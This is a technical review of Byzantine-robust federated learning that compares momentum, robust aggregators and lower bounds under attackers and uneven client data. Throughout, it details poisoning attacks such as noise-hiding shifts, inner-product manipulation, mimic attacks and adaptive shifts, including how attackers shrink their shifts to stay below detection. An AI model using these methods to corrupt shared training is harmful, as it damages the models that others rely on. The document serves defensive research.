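The fractional derivative is a high-pass filter. It is the only one of these rules that suppresses persistent poison, but it suppresses the common gradient in the same way. If the honest gradient is 1 at every step, plain SGD moves the model by 100 in 100 steps, in units of the learning rate, while this rule moves it by about 11. Poison that was half the size of the honest gradient is still half its size after filtering. The filter also increases sampling noise.

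### Experiments without an attacker

Partohaghighi and colleagues compared FOFedAvg with federated averaging and other algorithms on nine datasets, including handwritten characters, photographs, tweets, chest X-rays and network traffic. They divided the data unevenly among clients. FOFedAvg usually performed best or close to it. On handwritten digits split very unevenly among 1,000 clients, it reached 60% accuracy in 60 rounds, while federated averaging took 215 rounds.

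Long memory probably doesn't explain these gains. In several tests, accuracy rose as α approached 1, with the clearest improvement above 0.97. At α = 0.97, recent changes of 0.01 and 4 multiply the step by 0.89 and 1.06, so the rule is almost ordinary SGD. In a test on evenly divided digits, α = 0.5 and α = 0.97 both gave 96.7%. The best result there, 99.1%, came from α = 1.5, outside the range the theory covers. At that value the exponent 1−α is negative, so large recent movement shrinks the next step instead of enlarging it. *More Optimal Fractional-Order Stochastic Gradient Descent for Non-Convex Optimization Problems* (Partohaghighi, Marcia and Chen, 2025), an earlier paper on a related method, had already identified the difficulty of tuning and stabilising the exponent as a common limitation of such methods.

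Some of the baselines also look suspicious. On chest X-rays with a severely uneven split, FOFedAvg scored 80.2% and federated averaging 3.4%. The task has only two classes, so reversing every answer from federated averaging would make it 96.6% accurate. Its low score is more likely due to a fault in the labels or the evaluation than to a weakness of averaging. Results for fractional methods in other fields are mixed. Wahab and colleagues cite extensive simulations by Bershad, Wen and So in which fractional versions of a standard signal-processing algorithm did no better than the ordinary version on noisy data.

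None of the FOFedAvg experiments included an attacker. The network-traffic dataset contains cyberattacks, but only as categories for the model to recognise. The paper's claims of robustness therefore concern uneven data. Partohaghighi and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that "persistent poisoned gradients will also be integrated over time" and that the fractional step offers no protection against Byzantine clients. They recommend combining FOFedAvg with a median, a trimmed mean or Krum when attackers may be present, but leave studying these combinations to future work.

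## When does momentum expose an attacker?

The strongest case for temporal averaging as a defence comes from combining ordinary momentum with robust aggregators, which other researchers had already done. The attacks that defeated robust aggregators around 2019 relied on sampling noise to hide poisoned gradients, and momentum reduces that noise. If each client averages its own gradients before sending them, the honest clients' vectors become more similar, and a steady push in one direction becomes easier to detect.

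### Attacks that fit inside the noise

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker can do much harm with small shifts, contrary to the assumption behind early defences that harmful vectors must be far from everyone else's. For each model parameter, the attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest clients' values. All the Byzantine clients then send the mean shifted by z standard deviations. The attacker doesn't need to see the honest updates, because it can get good estimates from the clients it controls, which hold similar data.

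The attacker chooses z so that some honest clients' values will probably lie further out on the same side. Together with the Byzantine clients, these clients form a majority, so the attacker's value becomes the median. With 24 Byzantine clients out of 50, the attacker needs only two honest clients further out, and z can be as large as 1.75. With 5 out of 25, the attacker needs eight, which lowers the limit on z to about 0.47.

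The same vectors defeat Krum, which selects a client whose gradient has close neighbours. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in each of d parameters. The squared distance between two honest gradients then averages 2dσ². The attacker's vector is shifted from the honest mean by zσ in every parameter but has no noise of its own, so its squared distance from an honest gradient averages (1+z²)dσ². When z is below 1, the attacker's vector is closer on average to the honest gradients than they are to one another.

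A shift of 0.3σ is smaller than the noise in any single gradient, but over 1,000 steps it adds up to 300σ, while independent noise adds up to only about 32σ. Baruch and colleagues used a fifth of the clients to cut an image classifier's accuracy by 50%. They also planted backdoors using shifts within the same range.

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) describes inner-product manipulation, a class of attacks that exploit a gap in the guarantees for robust aggregators. Those guarantees limited the distance between the combined update and the honest average. But to reduce the loss, the combined update must also have a positive inner product with the true gradient, meaning that it points at least partly the same way. Near a minimum the true gradient is short, so an update can be close to it and still point in the opposite direction.

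Against Krum, the Byzantine clients all send the honest average multiplied by a small negative number, such as −0.1. Because their vectors are identical, each has several neighbours at distance zero, and Krum tends to select one of them. Against the median, they send large values with the wrong sign. In an example from the paper, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. When two Byzantine clients send −4 and −2, the median becomes −0.1.

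Noise also makes this possible. If 12 of 25 clients attack the median in this way, the result in each parameter is the most extreme honest value on the attackers' side. With normally distributed noise, that value is on average 1.67σ from the mean, so the median tends to have the wrong sign wherever the true gradient is smaller than 1.67σ. Client momentum with β = 0.9 narrows the spread of honest values that the attackers exploit, which reduces this threshold to 0.38σ. It doesn't help the server find the attackers, whose values are conspicuous anyway.

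The plain mean resists the small version of the attack better than Krum does. If 11 of 25 clients send −0.1 times the gradient, the mean still points in the right direction, with 52% of the gradient's magnitude.

### Why the server needs to connect a client's gradients

*Learning from History*, by Karimireddy and colleagues, proves that a large class of methods, called permutation-invariant, can't fully recover from such attacks. A method is permutation-invariant if shuffling the clients' gradients differently within each round doesn't change its output, which means it ignores which client sent which gradient. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum all belong to this class.

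For any such method, there is a training problem on which its expected loss stays above the minimum by at least an amount of order

δσ²/μ

Here μ is the lowest curvature of the loss. More rounds of training don't remove this error, and it grows without limit as the loss becomes flatter. The result holds even when all honest clients draw from the same data.

The proof constructs two situations that look the same to the server but have different correct answers. In one example, there are 600 clients, up to 60 of them Byzantine, and the loss has curvature 1.

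In the first situation, every client is honest and has a 1-in-60 chance each round of drawing a rare batch. When a client draws one, its gradient is x − 7.7σ instead of x. The average gradient is x − 0.13σ, so the minimum is at x = 0.13σ.

In the second situation there are no rare batches, every honest gradient is x, and the minimum is at 0. But in each round, a random subset of the 60 Byzantine clients sends x − 7.7σ. The Byzantine clients choose the size of this subset by imitating the chance process in the first situation.

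In both cases the server receives about ten unusual gradients per round, and their number varies randomly in the same way. The imitation fails only if that number exceeds 60 in some round. The proof shows that, with probability at least one half, this never happens in a training run of up to about 1.2 million rounds in this example. If it never does, a permutation-invariant method gives the same answer in both cases, and no single answer can be within 0.06σ of both minima.

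A record of which client sent each gradient would distinguish the two situations. After 600 rounds in the first situation, each of the 600 clients has sent about ten unusual gradients. In the second, 60 clients have sent about 100 each and the other 540 have sent none.

Karimireddy and colleagues present the theorem as showing that a defence needs history, but the proof also covers some rules that use history. It applies to any rule whose output stays the same when the gradients are shuffled within each round. Server momentum is such a rule if it averages the outputs of a median or Krum, because shuffling a round's gradients doesn't change that round's output. This holds for every β, and for the longer-memory rules when the server applies them after aggregation.

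Client momentum is different because each client averages only its own gradients, so shuffling gradients between clients before averaging would change the averages. In the example, a very long average removes the randomness. In the first situation, the averages of all 600 clients settle at an offset of −0.13σ. In the second, 540 settle at zero and 60 at −1.29σ, and a median over clients correctly gives zero.

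Honest clients keep the history themselves, so the server doesn't need to keep records or even know which client sent which average. But the aggregator must be nonlinear for this to work, because with a plain mean, client momentum is equivalent to server momentum.

### A shift of 0.3σ

Suppose 5 of 25 clients use the attack of Baruch and colleagues, shifting every parameter by 0.3σ. Honest clients send momentum, which reduces their noise but not the attackers' constant shift.

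The last row of the table compares Krum scores, assuming the model has many parameters with independent noise. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, so a ratio below 1 means it selects an attacker's update.

| | Raw gradients | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest noise (standard deviation) | σ | 0.23σ | 0.07σ |
| Shift of 0.3σ, in standard deviations | 0.3 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Attacker's Krum score divided by an honest client's | 0.49 | 1.05 | 7.4 |

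With raw gradients, Krum selects an attacker in practically every round. With β = 0.9, it selects an honest client by a narrow margin. The attacker then deviates by only 1.3 standard deviations in any single parameter, and about one honest client in ten lies further out on the same side. The attacker stands out because it deviates this much in every parameter at once. With β = 0.99, a single parameter is nearly enough to expose the attacker, because fewer than one honest value in 80,000 lies as far out as the attacker's.

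Momentum exposes inner-product manipulation in the same way. If the gradient has length 0.5 and the noise has a typical length of 1, an attacker who sends −0.1 times the gradient is 0.55 from the honest average, well within the noise. Momentum with β = 0.9 reduces the noise to 0.23 but leaves the attackers' vectors at 0.55, more than twice as far from the average as a typical honest vector.

The attacker can respond by reducing its shift to 0.069σ at β = 0.9 or 0.021σ at β = 0.99, which keeps the shift at 0.3 standard deviations of the honest clients' momentum. The ratio of Krum scores then returns to 0.49, and Krum selects an attacker again.

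But the attack now does much less damage. If the loss is ½x² in each parameter and Krum picks an attacker every time, the model settles 0.3σ from the minimum without momentum and 0.069σ from it with β = 0.9. The excess loss is proportional to the square of this distance, so momentum cuts it by a factor of 19, or 199 with β = 0.99. The server still can't tell which five clients are responsible. Momentum can expose an attacker who keeps using the old shift, but it only limits the harm from one who adapts.

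### Centered clipping and its guarantee

To use the smaller spread, Karimireddy and colleagues first specify what an aggregator should achieve. Suppose that any two honest vectors have an expected squared distance of at most ρ², and let x̄ be the honest average. An aggregator with output x̂ is robust if

E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ cδρ²

for some constant c, as long as δ stays below a limit that depends on the aggregator. With no attackers, the aggregator must return the exact average. With attackers, its error may grow with their share and with the honest spread, as the earlier lower bound for single-round rules makes unavoidable. Momentum reduces ρ², and the permitted error falls with it.

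Their own aggregator is centered clipping. It starts from a reference point v, normally the previous round's result, and updates it by

v ← v + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

If a client's vector lies within a distance τ of v, the rule uses it unchanged. If it lies further away, the rule moves it straight toward v until the distance is τ. Each client can then move the result by at most τ/n, and all the Byzantine clients together by at most δτ.

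For the earlier values 5.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with v = 1 and τ = 0.5, clipping reduces 5.8 to 1.5. The mean is then 1.14, compared with 2.0 without clipping. The rule depends on a good reference point, v, which Özfatura and colleagues later attacked.

Unlike the median, centered clipping doesn't discard unusual vectors entirely. Karimireddy and colleagues ran another test without attackers, using data in which some digits were more common than others. The median-type rules again learned only the most common classes and got no higher than 75% accuracy, a limit that centered clipping exceeded.

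The proof for centered clipping is much weaker than these examples suggest. After l repetitions of the update, the expected squared error is at most

3(9.7δ)ˡ E‖v₀ − x̄‖² + 4000δρ²

where v₀ is the starting point. The first term shrinks only if δ is below 1/9.7, and the theorem covers δ up to 0.1. At that value the second term is 400ρ². A server that could pick out any one honest client and copy its vector would have an expected squared error of no more than ρ². Karimireddy and colleagues say that they didn't try to optimise the constants. The bound establishes how the error depends on δ and ρ, but its numerical value is too large to be useful.

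With client momentum and any aggregator that meets the definition, they prove that the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) )

This goes to zero as training continues, so the attackers can slow training but can't stop it. The guarantee covers anything Byzantine clients might send, including shifts they shrink to avoid detection.

The longer the planned training, the closer β must be to 1, so that the noise in the averaged honest gradients keeps falling. The learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1−β. Otherwise, the model would move too far over the longer averaging window, and the old gradients would be out of date.

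Attackers can greatly increase the number of rounds needed. With 100 clients and no attackers, 1/n + δ is 0.01. With ten attackers it is 0.11, so, ignoring constants, reaching the same accuracy takes eleven times as many rounds. Recruiting more clients barely helps if a tenth of them are still Byzantine, because δ stays at 0.1.

### Experiments from 2020 to 2022

Before this theory existed, *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2020) compared the two places for momentum by training 440 small image classifiers. The experiments used both attacks and three aggregators: the median, a version of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring updates, and Bulyan, which combines Krum with a form of trimmed mean.

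Moving momentum from the server to the clients improved accuracy by about 5 to 50 percentage points in every setting except one, where Krum faced inner-product manipulation with nearly half the clients Byzantine. In one digit-recognition test with 12 Byzantine clients out of 51, the attack of Baruch and colleagues reduced the best accuracy by 15% with server momentum and by 1% with client momentum and Bulyan.

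They also measured whether the conditions for the aggregators' guarantees held. For the median, the variance of honest gradients multiplied by the number of honest clients must be less than the squared length of the true gradient. With 20 honest clients, the standard deviation of the noise must be less than about 22% of the gradient's length. Fewer than 2% of the runs under attack met the median's or Krum's condition at even one step, and none met it for more than 4 of 3,000 steps. Client momentum clearly helped in these tests, but the older proofs don't explain why.

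El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that client momentum can also make matters worse. Near a minimum, or where the loss curves sharply, successive gradients may point in opposite directions and cancel, so the average can lose more of the gradient than of the noise. In their runs, successive gradients agreed in direction for about the first dozen steps, then alternated between agreeing and disagreeing. They suggest a lower β or a return to server momentum in such phases.

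In 2021, Karimireddy and colleagues tested their method by training a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used 25 clients and made 100 passes over the data. Five clients were Byzantine in most tests, and eleven in the tests of inner-product manipulation. Each client used batches of 32 images, a small size that makes honest gradients noisier and attackers harder to detect.

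Without momentum, the attack of Baruch and colleagues significantly reduced the accuracy of every robust aggregator, including centered clipping. Momentum generally improved all of them. Centered clipping with momentum did best in almost every test, and against both noise-hiding attacks it nearly matched training without attackers. These tests had 20% and 44% Byzantine clients, well above the 10% that the proof for centered clipping covers.

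Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) later closed part of that gap in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* by proving convergence for any Byzantine minority. They objected that centered clipping requires advance knowledge of the noise level and tolerates too few attackers. They instead used aggregators whose output is no farther from the honest average than λ times the largest distance between two honest vectors, so a smaller λ gives a better guarantee.

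With 5 Byzantine clients out of 25, no rule can have a λ below 0.25. The geometric median has a λ of 2.03, a variant of Krum has 2.15, and minimum-diameter averaging has 0.5. Minimum-diameter averaging takes the mean of the 20 vectors whose largest pairwise distance is smallest.

The proof's central step is that the honest clients' momentum vectors converge toward one another during training, so any bound proportional to the largest distance between them also shrinks. In image-classification tests with four attacks, Farhadkhani and colleagues found that client momentum and resilient averaging worked best together, while either one alone performed poorly against some of the attacks.

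### Removing suspects

A server could also use the history of each client to exclude attackers. In 2018, Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, gave such a history-based method for convex losses, which have no misleading local minima. To come within ε of the minimum, it needs a number of rounds of order

1/(ε²n) + δ²/ε²

apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 clients and ten attackers, the two terms are equal, so the attack roughly doubles the number of rounds. Under the bound of Karimireddy and colleagues it multiplies them by eleven, although that bound measures accuracy differently.

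The smaller error depends on a stronger assumption about noise. If honest gradients never lie beyond a known limit, the server can clip every gradient at that limit without changing the honest ones. The squared error from attackers is then proportional to δ² instead of δ. Karimireddy and colleagues assume only finite variance, which allows occasional extreme gradients, and argue that this is more realistic for neural networks.

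Allen-Zhu, Ebrahimian, Li and Alistarh extended the method to non-convex losses in 2021, still assuming bounded noise. They also guaranteed convergence to a local minimum, whereas under the guarantee of Karimireddy and colleagues, training may end at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the 2021 algorithm either removes suspected clients permanently or clears its list of suspects at regular intervals. Permanent removal could exclude an honest client, and clearing the list adds a setting to tune.

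A cumulative record can reveal smaller shifts than momentum can. After t rounds, a constant shift of 0.3σ has added up to 0.3tσ, while a client's noise has added up to about √t·σ. The shift amounts to 3 standard deviations after 100 rounds and 6 after 400, and it keeps growing. With momentum at β = 0.9, the shift levels off at 1.3 standard deviations. An attacker has to reduce its average shift as training goes on to stay hidden from the cumulative record.

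### Momentum after aggregation

Despite these results, server momentum suits small devices that connect only occasionally, because clients don't have to store anything between rounds. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies momentum to the output of a robust aggregator. It uses Nesterov's version, which gives the newest gradient extra weight.

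Their convergence bound agrees with the argument about permutation-invariant methods. The aggregator determines how far the combined gradient can deviate from the true one, and this sets an error floor that momentum can't lower. At a fixed learning rate, momentum raises the floor in the bound. With β = 0.9, the floor is 172 times as high as without momentum, partly because this form of momentum takes steps about ten times as long.

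Server momentum can still speed up training. In tests on CIFAR-10 with similar data at all 40 clients, Xu and colleagues found that their method learned faster than several client-momentum methods and reached higher peak accuracy. The attacks were flipped labels, reversed gradients and a large inner-product manipulation, in which attackers sent −10 times the honest average.

On handwritten digits, however, the method gave high accuracy under both noise-hiding attacks only with centered clipping. Under the attack of Baruch and colleagues, it collapsed with Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. Under the small form of inner-product manipulation, it collapsed again with the trimmed mean and Bulyan. With Krum, the model stayed at chance level for about 700 steps and then reached only about 85% accuracy.

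That success doesn't contradict the theorem. Centered clipping followed by server momentum still ignores which client sent each gradient, so on some problems an error of order δσ²/μ must remain. On an easy task, an error of that size may be too small to affect accuracy much.

### Conditions for the guarantee

The guarantees for client momentum assume that all honest clients have the same expected gradient (ζ = 0 in the earlier notation). Momentum averages out noise but not lasting differences between clients, so the honest clients' vectors become close to each other only under this assumption.

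Honest clients must also form a majority. If half the clients send one vector and half send another, the server cannot tell from the vectors which half is honest. A defense can fail even before attackers make up half the clients, as Krum did when nearly half were Byzantine.

Finally, momentum can expose an attacker only if the same clients remain Byzantine throughout. Xie and colleagues let the attacker control different clients in different rounds, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that their lower bound then applies to every algorithm. In the example with 600 clients, an attacker that could move freely among them would spread the unusual gradients evenly, so each client would send about ten in 600 rounds, just as if all the clients were honest.

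## Can it separate poison from unusual honest data?

The guarantees for client momentum require clients to have the same expected gradient, but federated clients rarely do. When their data differ, an attacker can imitate an honest client with unusual data, and no amount of averaging over time will expose the attacker.

### The same messages, two right answers

Suppose nine clients have the loss ½x² and a tenth has ½(x−10)². At any model x, the nine send the gradient x and the tenth sends x − 10. If the tenth client is honest, training should minimise the average of all ten losses, which gives x = 1. If someone has poisoned its data, training should minimise the average of the other nine, which gives x = 0.

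The server receives the same ten numbers whether the tenth client is honest or poisoned. Keeping a record of each client, averaging over thousands of rounds, or sending out unusual models to test the clients doesn't help, because the tenth client always returns x − 10. A deterministic rule therefore ends at the same x in both cases. The correct values of x are 1 apart, so the rule is off by at least 0.5 in at least one case. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because the average errors in the two cases still add up to at least 1.

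| Rule | Final x | Error if the tenth client is honest | Error if it is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Median or Krum | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Centered clipping, τ = 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These results are the same for every β because momentum doesn't change where training settles. In centered clipping, the final x rises from 0 to 1 as the clipping radius τ grows from 0 to 9, so setting τ amounts to deciding how much to trust the tenth client.

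In the earlier example with 600 clients, a record of who sent what did expose the attackers. Honest clients sent unusual gradients only by chance, so a client that kept sending them stood out. Here, an honest client with unusual data sends unusual gradients in every round, as an attacker does.

Sampling noise doesn't help the server tell poison from unusual honest data either, because an attacker can add similar noise. Momentum then lets the server measure the tenth client's offset of −10 more precisely, but the offset is the same size whether the client's data is poisoned or honest. FOFedAvg is claimed to preserve minority signals, but a rule that preserves this client's influence does so in both cases. The server needs information from outside the messages, such as a small set of trusted data.

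The attack takes no special skill, because a client that follows the agreed procedure on data whose best model is 10 will send exactly these gradients.

### How large the unavoidable error is

Karimireddy and colleagues, in their bucketing paper, turn this argument into a general lower bound. A fraction δ of the clients send gradients that differ from everyone else's by ζ/√δ, where ζ is the limit on heterogeneity. If these clients are honest, they shift the average gradient by δ · ζ/√δ = √δ·ζ. If they are Byzantine, the right shift is zero. Any algorithm must miss one of the two by at least half the distance, so in one case the squared length of the true gradient at its final model is at least

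δζ²/4

For a loss with curvature μ, the excess loss is then at least δζ²/(8μ). (The paper mistakenly has 4μ in the denominator, which doesn't affect the order of the bound.) Setting μ = 1, δ = 0.1 and ζ² = 10 gives the ten clients above, with a bound of 0.25, or 0.5².

The bound holds for any method of processing the clients' messages, and it doesn't depend on how long training runs. It applies to smooth losses with a single minimum, even when every client computes exact gradients on all its data. The earlier lower bound of order δσ²/μ applied only to methods that ignore which client sent which gradient, so it doesn't cover client momentum.

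Even small groups of attackers can be effective because the unavoidable gradient error scales with the square root of the Byzantine fraction. Cutting that fraction from 10% to 1% lowers the error only from 0.16ζ to 0.05ζ. This is because ζ limits only the average difference between clients, so a smaller group can be more extreme without exceeding the limit.

Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that client momentum with a suitable robust aggregator comes within a constant factor of this limit. After T rounds, the average squared length of the true gradient is at most of order

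cδζ² + σ√((cδ + 1/n)/T) + 1/T

where c measures the quality of the aggregator, and the formula omits constants that describe the loss. The second and third terms shrink as training continues. The first stays, and adding clients doesn't reduce it if the Byzantine fraction remains the same.

### What a limit on heterogeneity buys

A stronger assumption gives a smaller error. *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives* (Murata, Niwa and colleagues, 2024) assumes that every honest client's expected gradient lies within ζ_max of the common one. This rules out a small group of extreme honest clients, which a limit on only the average squared difference, ζ²_mean, would allow. The paper also assumes that very large sampling errors are extremely rare and that individual gradients have bounded length.

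Momentum Screening keeps a client's momentum vector only if at least half of all the vectors lie within a distance τ of it, and the server averages the vectors it keeps. With the right τ, screening leaves all honest vectors unchanged, whereas centered clipping may shorten them. Momentum reduces the noise, so τ can fall toward a value of order ζ_max as training proceeds.

The remaining squared gradient is of order δ²ζ²_max, where δ is the Byzantine fraction, and Murata and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a better order in the worst case. This is smaller than δζ²_mean when δ is below (ζ_mean/ζ_max)². They measured ratios of ζ_max to ζ_mean between about 1 and 3 on two image datasets and one realistic federated dataset. Their rate is better for Byzantine fractions up to 25% at a ratio of 2 and up to 11% at a ratio of 3.

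The advantage is smallest when one honest client's data differs greatly from the rest, as the unusual hospital's does. Murata and colleagues give the example of 20 clients, 19 of which hold random samples of all classes while the last holds only one class. Such an outlier makes ζ_max much larger than ζ_mean. In the ten-client example, with the tenth client honest, ζ_max is 9 and ζ_mean is 3. With δ = 0.1, the two rates are almost the same, at 0.81 and 0.9.

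Screening also needs a value for τ. The tenth client's gradient is 10 away from the others, so a τ of 10 or more keeps it and leads to x = 1, while a smaller τ rejects it and leads to x = 0. The right choice depends on whether the tenth client is honest, which can't be determined from the messages. If it is honest, ζ_mean is 3, and if it is poisoned, the honest clients don't differ at all.

Suppose the server does know, perhaps from earlier studies of similar clients, that no two honest gradients differ by more than 2. It can safely reject x − 10. But an attacker who knows the limit will send x − 2, which passes the test and moves the final model to 0.2. Knowing the limit on heterogeneity therefore reduces the damage from 1 to 0.2 but doesn't identify the attacker.

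The error disappears in one case, when a single model can fit every honest client's data perfectly. All honest gradients reach zero at that model, so a persistent poisoned gradient stands out near the end of training. Karimireddy and colleagues prove convergence when the average squared difference between honest gradients and the common gradient is at most B² times the squared length of the common gradient, with B² below 1/(60cδ). They found that B² fell as they enlarged a digit classifier, which suggests that larger models come closer to meeting the condition.

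The condition is strict, though. With 10% Byzantine clients and c = 1, B must be below 0.41. With c = 4,000, the value proved for centered clipping, B must be below 0.0065. Whether one model can fit everyone also depends on the data. A large network may fit both common and rare patients if their images look different, but it can't fit two hospitals that give the same image different labels. The ten-client example falls outside the theorem because no x minimises both ½x² and ½(x−10)².

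### Attackers who look like honest clients

Heterogeneity also helps hide the attack of Baruch and colleagues, which momentum would otherwise expose. The attack shifts each parameter by 0.3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The table gives the size of this shift in standard deviations of the vectors that honest clients send, assuming that lasting differences between clients also have standard deviation σ.

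| Honest clients' data | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 0.3 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Lasting differences as large as the noise | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The shift in the second row never exceeds 0.3 standard deviations, however close β comes to 1. Experiments by Karimireddy and colleagues are consistent with this. When they sorted handwritten digits by label and divided them among the honest clients, momentum alone was not enough against either noise-hiding attack. Adding bucketing helped.

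The mimic attack relies on heterogeneity alone. All the Byzantine clients copy the same honest client's vector in every round. To choose that client, they use roughly the first pass over the data to estimate the direction in which honest vectors differ most, then pick the client that lies furthest along it. Because an honest client computed every vector they send, a test of whether a single vector looks honest can't reject the copies.

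Suppose ten honest clients hold a value of +1 and ten hold −1, so the honest average is 0. Five attackers copy a client that holds +1. The mean of the 25 values is 0.2, but the median is +1 because 15 clients now hold that value. Client momentum doesn't change these numbers, since the copied client's average over time is as genuine as its latest gradient.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack without momentum on balanced digits, with 25 clients, five of them Byzantine. Their remedy, bucketing, randomly groups the clients' vectors, averages each group, and applies the aggregator to those averages. In this test they used groups of two.

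| Aggregator | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, different data | Different data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centered clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The plain mean did best when clients had different data because the attackers, who copied one honest client, could only give that client extra weight. They raised its share of the average from 5% to 24% and lowered every other honest client's share to 4%. The robust rules amplified this imbalance by treating the copied client's gradients as typical.

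A server could filter out exact copies by keeping only one of each set of identical vectors. But an attacker could add a little noise to each copy, or train on data similar to the target's. The server would then have to determine whether six hospitals sending similar updates are all real.

### Honest data treated as poison

A rule that readily rejects unusual updates will also reject honest ones. In the *Learning from History* test mentioned earlier, median-type rules got no higher than 75% accuracy without any attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues used a version of the digit dataset in which each class was half as common as the one before. They shuffled the data, divided them equally among 16 honest clients, and had each client compute its gradient on one example at a time.

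About half of the gradients in a round then came from the most common digit and a quarter from the second most common. The median, the geometric median and Krum picked gradients typical of these two classes. The 75% ceiling is exactly the two classes' share of the data. A model that gets two classes right and the other eight wrong has an average per-class accuracy of only 20%. The trimmed mean and centered clipping didn't have this ceiling because they let gradients from rarer classes contribute.

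Every client in this test had the same mixture of digits, so their gradients differed only by sampling noise. Larger batches solve the problem, and long enough temporal averages would too, though they might have to be very long. The rarest class makes up about one example in 1,000. At any time, about four in five clients would have seen none of it in their last 200 gradients, roughly the span of momentum with β = 0.99, so a median across clients would still ignore that class.

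When different clients hold different classes, larger batches and longer averages no longer help, because a client without a class never computes a gradient for it. In the bucketing paper's test with such clients and no attackers, described earlier, bucketing raised Krum's accuracy from 89.9% to 93.3%, the coordinate-wise median's from 80.4% to 95.6% and the geometric median's from 82.6% to 97.3%.

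Bucketing works because averages over groups of s clients vary less than single clients do, with the variance reduced by a factor of s. However, one Byzantine client can corrupt its whole group, so the corrupted share of the inputs can rise by the same factor. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that bucketing reduces heterogeneity only on average over random groupings. In some rounds it may not reduce it at all, and attackers can do the most damage then. The paper instead proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each vector with those closest to it before aggregation and gave consistently smaller errors in the paper's comparison.

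Neither technique can beat the lower bound. If the server pairs up the ten clients from the first example, the tenth client's pair sends x − 5 and the other four pairs send x. The median is still x, so the model still settles at 0, which is wrong if the tenth client is honest.

### Byzantine-robust Muon

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) examines how momentum behaves with both attackers and uneven data. Each honest client sends its momentum, and the server applies a robust aggregator. The server then takes a Muon step, which treats each layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts the combined momentum so that the update is about equally strong in all the matrix's main directions.

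Their convergence bound separates the effects of noise and heterogeneity. In this report's notation, and leaving out terms that vanish with more rounds and smaller steps, the average length of the true gradient is at most

2κσ √((1−β)/(1+β)) · (1/√G + √2·cδ) + 4cδζ

G is the number of honest clients, and κ is a constant that depends on the size of the weight matrices. Here ζ is an upper bound on the average length of the differences between clients, not their average square. The formula assumes that these differences don't grow with the common gradient.

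The square root is the filter's response to random noise, so the first part of the bound shrinks as β approaches 1. The second part, 4cδζ, doesn't contain β. As Malinovsky and colleagues write, "Momentum does not attenuate persistent heterogeneity". The bound's numerical value is too pessimistic to be useful. For an exact geometric median and 20% Byzantine clients, the factor cδ is 8/3, so the second part alone allows a gradient more than ten times as long as the average honest difference.

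The main experiment trained a network with 11 million parameters on CIFAR-10 photographs, using 25 clients, five of them Byzantine. The data were split very unevenly, with most clients holding mainly a few classes. Training lasted 500 rounds with β = 0.9. The aggregator was a geometric median over random groups of two, and for comparison the researchers ran Muon with a plain mean over the same groups. The table gives accuracy averaged over the ten classes.

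| Attack | SGD, geometric median | Muon, geometric median | Muon, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Reversed average (−1 times the honest mean) | 29.2% | 78.4% | 88.3% |
| Small inner-product manipulation (−0.1 times) | 32.9% | 83.9% | 88.8% |
| Mimic | 29.7% | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Adaptive shift | 25.1% | 74.0% | not run |

In the adaptive attack, the Byzantine clients shift each parameter against the honest average by about 0.45 standard deviations of the honest vectors. This lowered Muon's accuracy by 14 percentage points and SGD's by nearly 15, so Muon's higher accuracy under attack mostly reflects better training. A further test supports this reading. It compared Muon with a similar method that lacks the matrix adjustment, starting both from the same trained network. Muon lost 1.9 points less under a strong reversal attack. Under a strong directional shift, the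 difference was 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Average accuracy also hides harm to particular classes. Without an attack, models trained with Muon correctly classified 72.4% of images in their worst class. Under the adaptive attack, that figure fell to 25.1%, with large variation between runs.

Plain averaging matched or beat the geometric median when there was no attack, and also under the reversed average, the small inner-product manipulation and the mimic attack. Five clients sending the reversed average reduce the mean to 0.6 times its honest value, but Muon's step hardly depends on the length of its input, so the attack has little effect. The geometric median gives less weight to honest clients with unusual data.

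A stronger attack reversed the ranking. In each round, the attackers tried four messages against the geometric median and sent the most harmful one. Accuracy with the mean fell from 88.7% to 10.0%, chance level for ten classes. Robust aggregation with the geometric median clearly helped, but accuracy still fell from 88.1% to 36.5%.

The researchers also varied how evenly they divided the data among clients, using a nominal Byzantine share of 30% (eight of the 25 clients) and the small inner-product manipulation. Accuracy was 69.1% with the very uneven division, 86.9% with a milder one, and 90.1% when clients had nearly the same mixture of classes. Uneven data alone explain little of this gap, since Muon reached 88.0% on the very uneven division without attackers. The result is consistent with a floor that grows with ζ, although Malinovsky and colleagues caution that it doesn't verify the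 constants in their theorem. Most of the geometric median's inputs may also have been corrupted, since eight attackers in groups of two can corrupt up to eight of the 13 groups.

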